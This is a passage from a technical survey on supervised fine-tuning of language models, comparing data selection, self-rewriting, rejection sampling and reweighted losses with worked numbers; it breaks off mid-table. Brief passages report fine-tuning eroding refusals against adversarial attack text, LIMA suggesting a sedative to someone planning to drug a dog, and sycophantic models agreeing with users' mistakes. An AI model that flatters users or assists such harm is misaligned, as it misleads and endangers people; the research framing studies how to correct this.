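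Imitation has since worked better for reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that a reasoning trace shows the steps, while an ordinary chat answer often shows only the result.

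Stronger teachers do not always train better students. Hou and colleagues found that, with one solution per problem, a student generalised better when trained on answers from a reinforcement-trained version of its own base model than on answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. A mixture of 70% from the related model and 30% from Qwen3-14B did better than either alone. Yu and colleagues report a 2026 study in which teachers that reasoned directly towards an answer were more useful than teachers that explored many branches.

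Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied how many of the facts in a fine-tuning dataset were new to the model. The model learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions about facts it had known before. Stopping training early avoided much of this harm. The new facts were correct, so the source gap on questions about them was zero. The harm came from the mismatch between the data and the model's knowledge, perhaps because the model learned to assert things whether or not it knew them.

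Later work suggests that changing the objective will not easily solve this. The reverse KL divergence did much worse than the forward one in the earlier experiment on recent news. Yu and colleagues similarly warn that versions of SFT that emphasise tokens the model already finds likely strengthen its existing beliefs and weaken the signal from new facts. Methods that keep a model close to what it knows may reduce the side effects of unfamiliar facts, but they also make those facts harder to learn.

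### Does SFT even match its source?

In the card game, a solver wrote answers that were always correct, so there was no source gap under the training rule. A model that matched this source would win every time. After SFT on 10,000 such answers, Lin and colleagues' Llama model won 71% of the time and their Qwen model won 61%.

Chu and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, peer-reviewed) had more trouble with SFT when the cards appeared as an image. They tried ten more SFT runs, varying the learning rate and which parts of the model were frozen, but none rose much above 30%, even though the training answers were again correct. They suggest that SFT overfitted to the reasoning tokens and neglected the tokens that identified the cards.

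In Lin and colleagues' text version, the fitting gap was 29 points for Llama and 39 for Qwen. Adding written reasoning to the data reduced the gap to 4 and 5 points with the same loss. The solver had found each formula by trying many combinations, but a model that must write the formula immediately can try few. Much of the gap therefore came from how the demonstrations presented the task, even though their answers were all correct.

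Open-ended writing has no success rate, so measuring the fit requires comparing whole collections of text. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (Rosmine, 2026) reports such a comparison. It is a blog post by one engineer, has not been peer reviewed, and promotes a rival training method that Rosmine offers as a service. That method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot reproduce its results, but the measurements of SFT are informative without them.

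Rosmine fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 185,000 web texts and compared their output with 2,000 held-out human texts. One measure was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which represents each text as a vector and uses a function k to score how similar two vectors are:

MMD² = E[ k(x, x′) ] + E[ k(y, y′) ] − 2 × E[ k(x, y) ]

Here x and x′ are human texts, and y and y′ are model texts. If both kinds of text have the same distribution, the average similarity within each kind equals the average similarity between them, and the result is zero. The best SFT result for the 14-billion-parameter model was 0.037. In a separate test, a judge model chose that model's text over the human text about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect match. Both figures are the best across many training and sampling settings, so they favor SFT.

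No sampling temperature fixed all of the model's errors. At a temperature of 1, where a perfectly fitted model would match the distribution of its source, 16.3% of the model's texts had three consecutive sentences that began with the same word, close to the human rate of 17.4%. But 36% of its texts contained non-English characters, compared with 0.1% of human texts. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 cut the non-English rate to 1% but raised the repetition rate to 53%.

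These figures are consistent with a model that fits common patterns well but gives rare tokens slightly too much probability. If one token in about 2,200 is stray and the errors are independent, 36% of 1,000-token texts will contain at least one stray token. Such a low error rate hardly changes the average SFT loss, but a reader would notice the errors.

The MMD figure is harder to interpret because even two finite samples of human text would not give exactly zero. Rosmine also started from models that had already had chat training and used language models to write the prompts, so models trained in other setups might fit their source text better or worse. The stray characters are stronger evidence of a poor fit, since the human texts contained almost none.

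## Can choosing or rewriting the data close the gap?

The SFT loss moves a model towards the distribution its dataset came from, so a developer can change the target by changing the data, without changing the loss. In the running example, deleting every C from the data changes the source from (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) to (0.375, 0.625, 0) and raises its expected reward from 0.60 to 0.75. The gap to the optimum with β = 0.2 shrinks from 0.21 to 0.06. A filter that misses a fifth of the Cs and discards a tenth of the other answers still raises the expected reward to 0.71.

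Filtering also moves the target away from the base model, which gives C a probability of 0.3. The table compares several ways of choosing the data. Its last column is KL(q || p_0), the divergence term in the penalised objective.

| Training data | A, B, C | Expected reward J | KL from p_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writers' answers | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| The writers' answers without C | (0.375, 0.625, 0) | 0.75 | 0.52 |
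| The base model's own answers without C | (0.14, 0.86, 0) | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Always the answer that p_0 finds likeliest | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Only A | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 2.30 |

Removing C from the writers' answers raises the reward by 0.15 but also raises the divergence by 0.36, so it improves the penalised objective only if β is below about 0.41. When β is higher, the unedited data score better, even though they still contain the bad answers.

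### Choosing good answers

A thousand well-chosen examples can turn a pretrained model into a fairly good assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. From Stack Exchange they kept highly rated questions whose top answer had a score of at least 10, then dropped answers that were too short, too long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. This filtering therefore selected for a uniform voice as well as quality.

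On 300 prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4 and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. In a separate test on a smaller model, ChatGPT graded answers from 1 to 6. The model scored about half a point higher when trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers than on 2,000 unfiltered ones, but using up to sixteen times as many filtered answers made no difference. One would expect this if the fitting gap was already small and the source gap was not, though a chatbot's grades are a crude measure.

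Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, the base model can already give good answers, and a small dataset only has to bring them out.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that a thousand general examples can be enough for style but not for reasoning. The study fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's data and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On a test of similar problems, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the mathematics model 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time. Preference judgements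 are therefore weak evidence that a small general dataset is enough, at least where questions have a right answer. With task-specific data, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also suggests that reasoning is less superficial than earlier work had found.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) reply that critics have exploited the hypothesis's vague terms. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many complex tasks need only a short program once that program can use the pretrained model. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of their tasks, which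 covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. However, getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took a program of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. The measure excludes the work of finding the program, so it doesn't show how many examples a developer needs to collect.

Style and ability are hard to separate. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes how small changes of style, such as opening with "To find", lead a model to work in steps and reach the right answer more often. Teaching only the form may also be enough if reinforcement learning later improves the reasoning, as *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports for a one-billion-parameter model.

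### Choosing answers that fit the model

Two correct answers can differ in how well they suit a particular model. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, propose a selection method called GRAPE. For each prompt, the developer gathers answers from several models or datasets, computes the probability that the base model gives to each, keeps the likeliest and runs ordinary SFT. (Taken literally, this rule also favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole.)

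They first tested it on about 80,800 prompts in coding, mathematics and logic, after discarding generated answers that failed a correctness check. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 on coding and mathematics tests after training on the likeliest answers. It averaged 38.8 with answers from the strongest model in the pool, which had 405 billion parameters, and only 31.7 with three times as many answers picked at random. In a second experiment, which drew on existing public datasets, the same model averaged 35.9 with the likeliest answers, 32.8 with random ones and 30.8 with what appear to be the least likely. (The row for the last group seems to be mislabelled.)

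These results support using fit to choose among good answers. In the first experiment the candidates had passed a correctness check, and in the second they came from curated training data or had won a preference comparison. Fit does not measure quality. In the running example, GRAPE would choose B over A every time, and the expected reward would stay at 0.60.

Zhang, Dai and Peng also found that training data can fit a model too closely. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4 after training on solutions sampled from an already fine-tuned version of itself, compared with 36.8 after training on the original dataset. They attribute the lower score to a loss of variety in the solutions.

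A dataset can also fit a model badly because of its prompts, and more answers from the same source would not supply the missing ones. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training*, placed pretraining texts and SFT examples on a two-dimensional map and looked for texts in regions where SFT examples were sparse. They used a larger model to turn those texts into questions and answers, then added these to the SFT data. Average scores rose by 3.8 points for one model and by about one point for two others.

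### Rewriting answers in the model's own style

If no existing answer fits, the model can rewrite the original. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7b-chat each prompt with its original answer as a reference and asked it to write its own response. For mathematics, they kept the original response if the two final answers differed. They then fine-tuned the same model on the new dataset with the ordinary loss.

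On a tool-use task, training on the rewritten answers raised accuracy from 19.6% to 36.6%, slightly more than training on the original answers (34.8%). Training on the original answers also lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 29.4% to 21.5%, while training on the rewritten answers left it at 29.1%.

Rewriting the data was less effective at preserving safety. Yang and colleagues measured how often the model refused harmful requests when an attacker added text designed to defeat its safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary school mathematics problems lowered this rate from 89% to 55%, and rewriting the solutions raised it only to 66%.

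They also fine-tuned this chat model on the LIMA data. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model, judged by GPT-4, fell from 66% to 41%, or to 59% when the answers were rewritten. The same examples had made a good assistant out of a raw pretrained model, but they damaged one that had already been through alignment training, so whether a dataset is an improvement depends on what the model would have written without it.

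#### Hinted Decoding

Does rewritten text really resemble the model's own? Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, develop a test that they call Distribution Discriminant Theory. It gives each token a score:

φ = log p(token) + H(p)

Here p is the model's distribution over the next token and H(p) is its entropy. Tokens sampled from the model score zero on average, and an unexpected token scores well below zero. If A, B and C are single tokens, the base model scores them −1.40, +0.39 and −0.31.

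Tokens from another source q score −KL(q || p) + H(p) − H(q) on average. The paper gives this average as −KL(q || p), which is exact only if the two distributions have equal entropy. A writer who always chose B would score +0.39, which is higher than the model's own text. The test therefore catches improbable tokens but can miss text that is more predictable than the model's. In the paper's experiments, a small number of improbable tokens accounted for most of the difference between outside answers and the model's own. Answers rewritten by simple prompting still scored as foreign, even when their style seemed right to a human reader.

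Hinted Decoding tries to fix this by mixing two versions of the model as it writes. The imitator sees the question and the reference answer, and the plain model sees only the question. At each token, the method combines their log-probabilities:

log p_mixed = (1 − λ) × log p_imitator + λ × log p_plain

The plain model's weight λ is the imitator's entropy multiplied by a constant and capped at 1. With a constant of 10, an entropy of 0.02 gives a weight of 0.2, and an entropy of 0.1 or more gives the plain model full control. The imitator therefore mostly determines the output where its entropy is near zero, which is often where correctness is at stake, and the plain model determines the wording elsewhere. Once the reasoning is finished, the plain model writes the final answer alone. If the reasoning is wrong, the answer will usually be wrong too, and a checker can discard the example.

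Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three models, each with seven billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They kept the model's first solution to a problem if it was correct and otherwise rewrote the reference solution. The table gives average scores on three competition benchmarks. All the training runs shown used the ordinary SFT loss, although the paper also proposes a modified loss called In-Distribution Finetuning.

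| Training data | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 33.5 | 43.6 |
| Solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | 23.9 | 30.1 | 39.4 |
| Own solutions, best of 16 | 23.6 | 34.2 | 42.7 |
| Solutions rewritten by simple prompting | 25.0 | 35.1 | 43.7 |
| Solutions rewritten by Hinted Decoding | 25.5 | 36.6 | 44.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a much stronger model, and its solutions had passed a correctness check, but they helped only the base model. The other two models, which had already had a lot of post-training, got worse. Hinted Decoding improved all three, though some of its gains over simple prompting were small. It did less for other abilities. On general reasoning tests, the instruction-tuned model fell from 61.8 to 59.9 with DeepSeek-R1's solutions and to 60.3 with Hinted Decoding, so most of the drop remained. Generating the data also raised the total compute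 for that model from 33 GPU-hours to 140.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt SFT Data for Better Reasoning Generalization*, train the model that rewrites the data. Their method, DART, uses reinforcement learning to train a copy of the base model to rewrite solutions. It rewards rewrites that reach the right final answer, and reduces the reward if they contain many tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. For Qwen3-0.6B, SFT on the original solutions lowered average accuracy across several reasoning and coding tests from 55.6% to 46.1%, while SFT on the rewritten ones raised it to 58.4%. They tested only two models, both very small, with about half a billion parameters each.

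### Sampling from the model and checking

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses no outside answers at all. The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the model, keeps those that pass a check and runs ordinary SFT on them. The source then becomes the base model restricted to passing answers. For any distribution q that gives only passing answers,

KL(q || p_0) = KL(q || p_0 restricted to passing answers) + log(1 / pass rate)

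The first term on the right is zero only when q is the restricted base model, so that is the closest distribution to p_0 among those that always pass the check. If the check rejects only C, the pass rate is 0.7 and the divergence is 0.36. The expected reward is 0.66, lower than the 0.75 from filtering the writers' answers, because B is still six times as likely as A under the base model.

Rejection sampling also produces little or no data for problems that the model rarely or never solves, so the dataset consists mostly of problems it already solves easily. Rewriting can produce data for the harder problems by using the reference answer, at least when the model can follow the reasoning. In the table above, rejection sampling helped the instruction-tuned model a little and made the reasoning model slightly worse. For Qwen3-0.6B, an iterated version called STaR reached 56.5%, about one point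 above the untrained model.

#### Trajectory-Mixed Supervision

Rejection sampling needs a checker, which rarely exists for open-ended answers. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, propose Trajectory-Mixed Supervision, which works without one. They run ordinary SFT, save ten versions of the model along the way, and have each version answer every training prompt. Then they go back to the original model and train it on the mixture, using the reference answer a quarter of the time and a saved version's answer otherwise. These answers come from models between p_0 and the fully fine-tuned one. (On-policy distillation differs in that the model currently in training writes the text.)

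To motivate the method, Khan and colleagues measured drift during SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics and also tested it on unrelated science questions.

| Training step | Mathematics | Science questions | Loss on held-out data | Loss on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.1% | 66.9% | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 500 | 52.5% | 59.1% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 56.5% | 52.3% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
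| 2,000 | 61.2% | 49.5% | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 45.2% | 0.98 | 0.04 |

They attribute the forgetting to the rise in held-out loss after step 1,000, when the model is fitting individual reference answers too closely. But two thirds of the decline on science questions had happened by then, while held-out loss was still falling, so a better fit to p_d was already damaging other abilities. Held-out loss is also a poor guide to quality on the target task, since mathematics scores kept rising after the loss began to rise. Zhou and colleagues also saw quality improve as held-out loss rose with LIMA, and chose their final model by reading its answers.

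Trajectory-Mixed Supervision prevented most of the forgetting. Ordinary SFT on a stronger model's solutions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on competition mathematics from 46.0% to 64.6% but lowered its score on the science questions from 84.1% to 53.2%. With Trajectory-Mixed Supervision, the model scored 64.9% on mathematics and 83.1% on science, close to the 65.4% and 83.8% it reached with reinforcement learning.

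In a control experiment, training on answers from the original model, whose distribution is p_0, still lowered the science score to 64.2%. SFT on unlimited samples from p_0 would change nothing, but one sampled answer per prompt is a narrow target, even when it comes from p_0. The mixture offers up to eleven answers per prompt, so its advantage may come from variety as much as from closeness to the model. Khan and colleagues found that forgetting was greater with methods that moved the model further from p_0, but this is a correlation. Their theorem relies on Pinsker's inequality, so it gives only an upper bound on forgetting for a given divergence.

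### When should quality outweigh fit?

Closeness to p_0 should decide between candidate answers when they are about equally good and the model has abilities worth keeping. The evidence for this is fairly strong in mathematics and coding, where experimenters could check that answers were correct before comparing ones that differed in closeness to p_0. It is strongest for models that have already had post-training. A raw pretrained model has fewer abilities to lose, which is probably why LIMA's data and DeepSeek-R1's solutions helped such models.

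Examples should be chosen for quality rather than fit when the base model's most likely answer is what needs to change. A sycophantic model, for example, is more likely to agree with a user's mistake than to correct it, so selection by fit would favour sycophantic answers, and rewriting in the model's own style could reintroduce the sycophancy. LIMA shows that a small number of examples may only weakly correct an existing habit. Only 13 of its 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, and the model went on to suggest a sedative to a user who planned to drug a neighbour's dog. Yang and colleagues' safety results are consistent with this, because their starting model was already safer than the data, so staying close to it preserved good behaviour.

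New facts are a harder case because a correct answer about an event after pretraining is improbable under p_0 however the model phrases it. Gekhman and colleagues' experiments suggest that learning many such facts does some harm. The developer has to either accept some of that harm or put the facts in the prompt.

In many other cases the two aims conflict less than they seem to, because much of the divergence between two authors is in their wording. Rewriting can remove that part while keeping the better content, as Hinted Decoding and DART try to do. But someone has to check that the rewrite preserves the content, and most of the successful examples had a final answer that a program could compare. Zhang, Liu and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with objectively correct answers and say their experiments do not show that the method could replace human feedback for aligning a model's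 values.

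## Can a different target for each token close the gap?

Choosing or rewriting data changes which answers a model trains on, but the target at each token is still one-hot. This target is too narrow when the dataset shows only one of several good continuations. Several recent methods keep the data fixed and change the target.

### The target behind a loss

Xie and colleagues write the target at one position as

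Q = γ × δ + (1 − γ) × π̃

Here δ is the one-hot distribution on the demonstrated token, γ is the weight on δ, from 0 to 1, and π̃ is the distribution that gets the remaining weight. Ordinary SFT sets γ to 1. Label smoothing, an older remedy for overconfidence, sets γ slightly below 1 and spreads the rest evenly over the vocabulary. Pure distillation sets γ to 0 and uses a teacher's probabilities as π̃.

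Most losses don't mention a Q, but their gradients imply one. Let p be the model's distribution over the next token, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. If the loss is the cross-entropy between Q and p, which differs from the forward KL divergence only by a constant, then g = p − Q. Xie and colleagues turn this around to find the target implied by any loss:

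Q = p − g

Suppose A, B and C are single tokens and the token in the data is A, to which the base model gives a probability of 0.1. The SFT gradient on A's logit is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the target is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. If we multiply the loss by the model's own probability for A, and treat that factor as a constant when computing the gradient, the gradient shrinks to −0.09 and the target to 0.19. The full target is (0.19, 0.54, 0.27), a mixture of 10% the one-hot distribution and 90% the current model. In general, multiplying the SFT loss by a weight between 0 and 1 sets γ to that weight and π̃ to the current model.

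Q is the target for a single step, and it changes with the model. Once A reaches 0.19, its target becomes 0.34, so a model that trains on this one demonstration for long enough still ends up always giving A. The weighting matters more when demonstrations of the same prompt vary. The weighted loss, averaged over the source, has the same gradient as −Σ p_d(y) × p_θ(y), which is lowest when the model always gives the source's most common answer, B in the running example. The first step from the base model lowers A's logit, although the writers give A three times as often as the base model does.

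### Filtered fine-tuning as a lower bound on reward

One argument for changing the SFT loss starts from its connection to expected reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, consider a filter that gives an answer a reward r of 1 if it passes and 0 if it does not. The model's expected reward J is then its pass rate. Let u(y) = p_θ(y) / p_d(y). If the source can produce every answer that the model can, then

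J(p_θ) = E[ u(y) × r(y) ], with y from p_d

(Without that assumption the right side can only be too small, so the bound below still holds.) For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, and the two sides are equal only at u = 1. Substituting this gives

J(p_θ) ≥ E[ r(y) × (1 + log u(y)) ] = c × E_pass[ log p_θ(y) ] + constant

Here c is the share of the source's answers that pass, and E_pass is the average over the passing answers. This average is the negative of the SFT loss on the filtered data, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the pass rate.

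The table applies the bound to a filter that rejects only C.

| Model | A, B, C | Pass rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Source without C | (0.375, 0.625, 0) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Mostly A | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Only A | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | −∞ |

The bound is exact when the model equals the source and becomes looser as the model moves away from it. For example, a model that always answers A passes every time, but its lower bound is minus infinity because it never gives B. The result therefore explains why SFT on filtered data tends to raise the pass rate, but it does not show that SFT is the best way to raise it. It also does not account for differences in quality among the answers that pass.

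In importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with an auxiliary distribution q. Repeating the derivation with p_θ/q in place of p_θ/p_d gives each answer's log-probability a weight of q/p_d. The bound is exact when q equals p_θ, but the weights can then become extreme, so Qin and Springenberg limit how far q may move from the source. In the Q formula, γ is the weight of the whole answer and π̃ is the current model.

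This placement works only for weights up to 1. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses iw-SFT as a baseline with clipping values of 0.2 and 1.8, taken from the original settings. At a weight of 1.8, the target for a token with probability 0.1 would be 1.72, which is not a valid probability.

Qin and Springenberg report that iw-SFT outperformed ordinary SFT on the same data, scoring 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found no such advantage with LLaMA-2-7B. iw-SFT averaged 33.0 on medical questions, against 33.4 for SFT, and 25.7 on coding, against 26.4. They were promoting a rival method, but the differing results suggest that the gain depends on the task or the model.

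### Weighting by the model's confidence

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for that token, as in the worked example. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive this method by rewriting the SFT gradient as if the model had written the answers itself and earned a reward only for reproducing the demonstration exactly. A model that gives the demonstration with probability p would earn that reward in a fraction p of its attempts, so each success must be weighted by 1/p to match the SFT gradient. Wu and colleagues blame this weight for unstable training and poor generalisation, and cancel it by multiplying the loss by p.

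The factor is less of a problem than it seems, because it cancels out how rarely the model would produce the demonstration itself. The SFT gradient on a logit is therefore never larger than 1 in size. DFT mainly makes the model learn less from tokens to which it assigns low probability.

DFT helped a lot in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked problems and tested them on five benchmarks. All five models had a higher average score with DFT than with SFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 21.3 to 23.6 with SFT and to 37.2 with DFT, while LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 1.0 to 6.3 with SFT and to 11.0 with DFT. However, they sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which favours any loss that concentrates probability on common continuations. Part of DFT's gain could come from a sharper distribution, which an SFT model can also get from sampling at a lower temperature.

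#### Adding an anchor

DFT has a feedback loop, because tokens that the model finds likely get larger weights and become likelier still. Zhu and colleagues measured how far models moved from p_0 during training on medical questions, and found that DFT moved them a long way. Their method, Anchored SFT, adds a penalty to the DFT loss:

loss = DFT loss + λ × KL(p_0 || p_θ)

Training LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions raised its average score from 31.4 to 33.4 with SFT and to 42.0 with Anchored SFT. DFT lowered the score to 29.2 in one of the paper's tables and 26.0 in another. DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 42.3 but took 21.6 hours, compared with about 40 minutes for Anchored SFT. The KL penalty was not enough by itself, since adding it to ordinary SFT gave only 31.0.

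In medicine, Anchored SFT's advantage over DFT shrank with more data. With 100,000 training questions, DFT rose to 38.1 while Anchored SFT fell to 40.0. In mathematics, Anchored SFT scored 30.5 to DFT's 26.0 with 100,000 examples, but 27.2 to DFT's 27.7 with 30,000. Keeping a frozen copy of the base model raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A version that trained only a small set of added parameters needed 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5 on the medical tests.

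Xie and colleagues express Anchored SFT in their formula by setting γ = p/(p + λ) and π̃ = p_0. For token A at the start of training, with λ = 0.05, this gives a target of 0.70, whereas the rule Q = p − g gives 0.19. The two targets describe the same update because the first comes with a step 0.15 times as large. Comparing targets from different losses therefore requires knowing their step sizes as well.

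#### Limiting steps and preserving variety

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* controls drift by limiting each step. It compares the model's probability for the demonstrated token with that of a recent copy of the model, and stops raising the probability once the ratio passes a limit. If the copy gives a token 0.1 and the limit is 1.2, training stops raising the token's probability at 0.12 until the copy is refreshed. When the limit is reached, the target in the Q formula changes from 1 to the model's current probability. The paper reports that training behaved much like iw-SFT but led to better final performance.

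In-Distribution Finetuning, the loss proposed alongside Hinted Decoding, is presumably one of the methods that adjust γ, since its theory is based on a measure of how far out of distribution each token is for the model.

GEM is meant to preserve variety. Xie and colleagues write its loss as the SFT loss minus the cross-entropy towards a copy of the model sharpened to a temperature of β. With β = 0.5, the sharpened base model gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.02, 0.78, 0.20). When the token in the data is A, GEM's gradient is (−0.98, 0.78, 0.20), while SFT's is (−0.9, 0.6, 0.3). So GEM pushes B, the strongest competitor, down more than SFT does and pushes C down less. GEM's implied target for B is negative, so the formula has to be extended to allow negative terms.

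The table shows where each loss has its minimum if the source keeps supplying fresh answers to the same prompt.

| Loss | Trust γ | Rest of the target | A, B, C at the minimum | Expected reward J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | None | (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) | 0.60 |
| DFT | p | Current model | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Anchored SFT, λ = 0.05 | p/(p + λ) | Base model | (0.02, 0.93, 0.05) | 0.58 |
| GEM, β = 0.5 | 1 | Minus a sharpened copy of the model | (0.32, 0.42, 0.26) | 0.57 |

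DFT converges to the source's most common answer, and the anchor in Anchored SFT only partly prevents this. GEM learns a flatter distribution than the source, although sampling from it at a temperature of 0.5 would recover the source exactly. None of these losses raises expected reward here, because none contains information about which answers are good. Like low-temperature sampling, DFT beats SFT only when the source's most common answer is better than its average answer.

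### When ordinary log likelihood wins

Whether to trust the model's confidence depends on how much the model already knows. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compare losses of the form

f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α

As α approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary SFT loss, −log p. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. The gradient on the demonstrated token's logit has size p^α × (1 − p). For a token with probability 0.1, that is 0.9 under ordinary SFT and 0.09 at α = 1. For a token with probability 0.9, the sizes are 0.1 and 0.09, so the losses differ mainly on unlikely tokens.

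The study measures a base model's strength on a task by the average probability it gives to the training tokens. The average was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, about 0.5 for medical reasoning, and about 0.01 for puzzles about letters drawn with text characters, which are unlikely to appear in pretraining data. Losses that favour likely tokens gave clearly better results in mathematics, while ordinary log likelihood did better on the puzzles. Li and colleagues found almost no difference on medical reasoning.

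They also tried ordinary SFT but skipped every token whose probability was below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 22.7 with ordinary SFT, 36.5 at α = 1 and 38.2 with this cut-off. Training on the unlikely tokens in these worked solutions apparently hurt more than it helped. Those tokens may have been arbitrary choices of wording or notation, since a strong model could have reached the same answer in its own way.

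The results of Xie and colleagues fit this pattern less well. On the same medical dataset, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 47.4 with SFT and 38.6 with probability weighting, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.4 with SFT and 47.4 with probability weighting. Either loss can therefore do much better than the other on a task of intermediate difficulty. Even in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better with SFT (40.6) than with probability weighting (32.2) when trained on verified solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The base model's average confidence is a useful guide, but a developer would still need to test both losses.

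### Teaching what the model does not know

The main objection to confidence weighting is that its gradient vanishes as the probability of the demonstrated token approaches zero. An unlikely token may be a mistake or an arbitrary choice, but it may also be what the model needs to learn. Suppose a sycophantic model begins its reply to a user's false claim with "Yes" 95% of the time and "No" 5% of the time, and the demonstration begins with "No". The gradient on "No" has size 0.95 under SFT and 0.0475 under DFT, so DFT would at first correct this habit twenty times more slowly.

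Xie and colleagues accept this objection and answer it with their own method, TARGET-SFT. They keep γ equal to the model's probability for the demonstrated token, but let a teacher help decide where the rest goes:

π̃ ∝ p^(1−η) × p_teacher^η

The parameter η, from 0 to 1, sets the teacher's influence. When the student is confident in the demonstrated token, training is close to SFT. When the student is not confident, most of the target comes from π̃, so the teacher can still supply a signal. Suppose the student gives "No" a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.9. With η = 1, the target for "No" is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.905, and the gradient is almost as strong as in SFT. With η = 0.5, the target is about 0.44.

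This reply works only if the teacher gives the training token a higher probability than the student does. If the teacher also gives "No" a probability of 0.05, the target is 0.0975 for any η, the same as with DFT. If both models give the correct name in a new fact a probability of 0.001, its target is only 0.002. The stored teacher distributions included only the 64 most likely tokens at each position, so any other token got no probability from the teacher.

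TARGET-SFT had the highest average score in all ten combinations of model and dataset that Xie and colleagues tested, beating the best alternative by 0.2 to 5.1 points. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it scored 38.1, compared with 16.7 for SFT, 32.9 for probability weighting and 30.8 for distillation. In one of the ten settings, TARGET-SFT and distillation used a lower sampling temperature than SFT, so the comparison with SFT is unfair there.

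The teacher was usually the instruction-tuned version of the same base model, with post-training that the student lacked, so some of the gain comes from better supervision. A developer who had such a teacher could also have started from it. The teacher seems to matter more than the adjustable weight. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a different dataset, fixing the weight at one half lowered the score only from 41.2 to 39.1, though other fixed weights did much worse.

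These experiments cover mathematics and medicine, and none tests a trait such as honesty. The closest evidence on alignment is the earlier sycophancy search, whose consistency terms took their targets from a frozen copy of the student. So for some failures, the teacher can be the same model with a different prompt that makes it behave better.

### Where would the right weights come from?

Shen and colleagues propose a general version of reweighting, which they call token priority. It rests on their second formula for the ideal distribution:

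P_ideal(x) ∝ Φ(x) × P_data(x)

The training loss multiplies each token's log-probability by the weight Φ. The formula is true by construction for answers in the data, since Φ is the ratio of the ideal distribution to the data distribution, but no weight can add an answer that the data lack. Knowing Φ exactly is as hard as knowing the ideal distribution.

Developers therefore have to use a substitute for Φ. The table shows the results of applying several substitutes to the source in the running example. Two of them depend on confidence, and these use the base model's probabilities. The last column shows the results with the rewards of A and C swapped.

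| Weight Φ | A, B, C after weighting | Expected reward J | J with rewards swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
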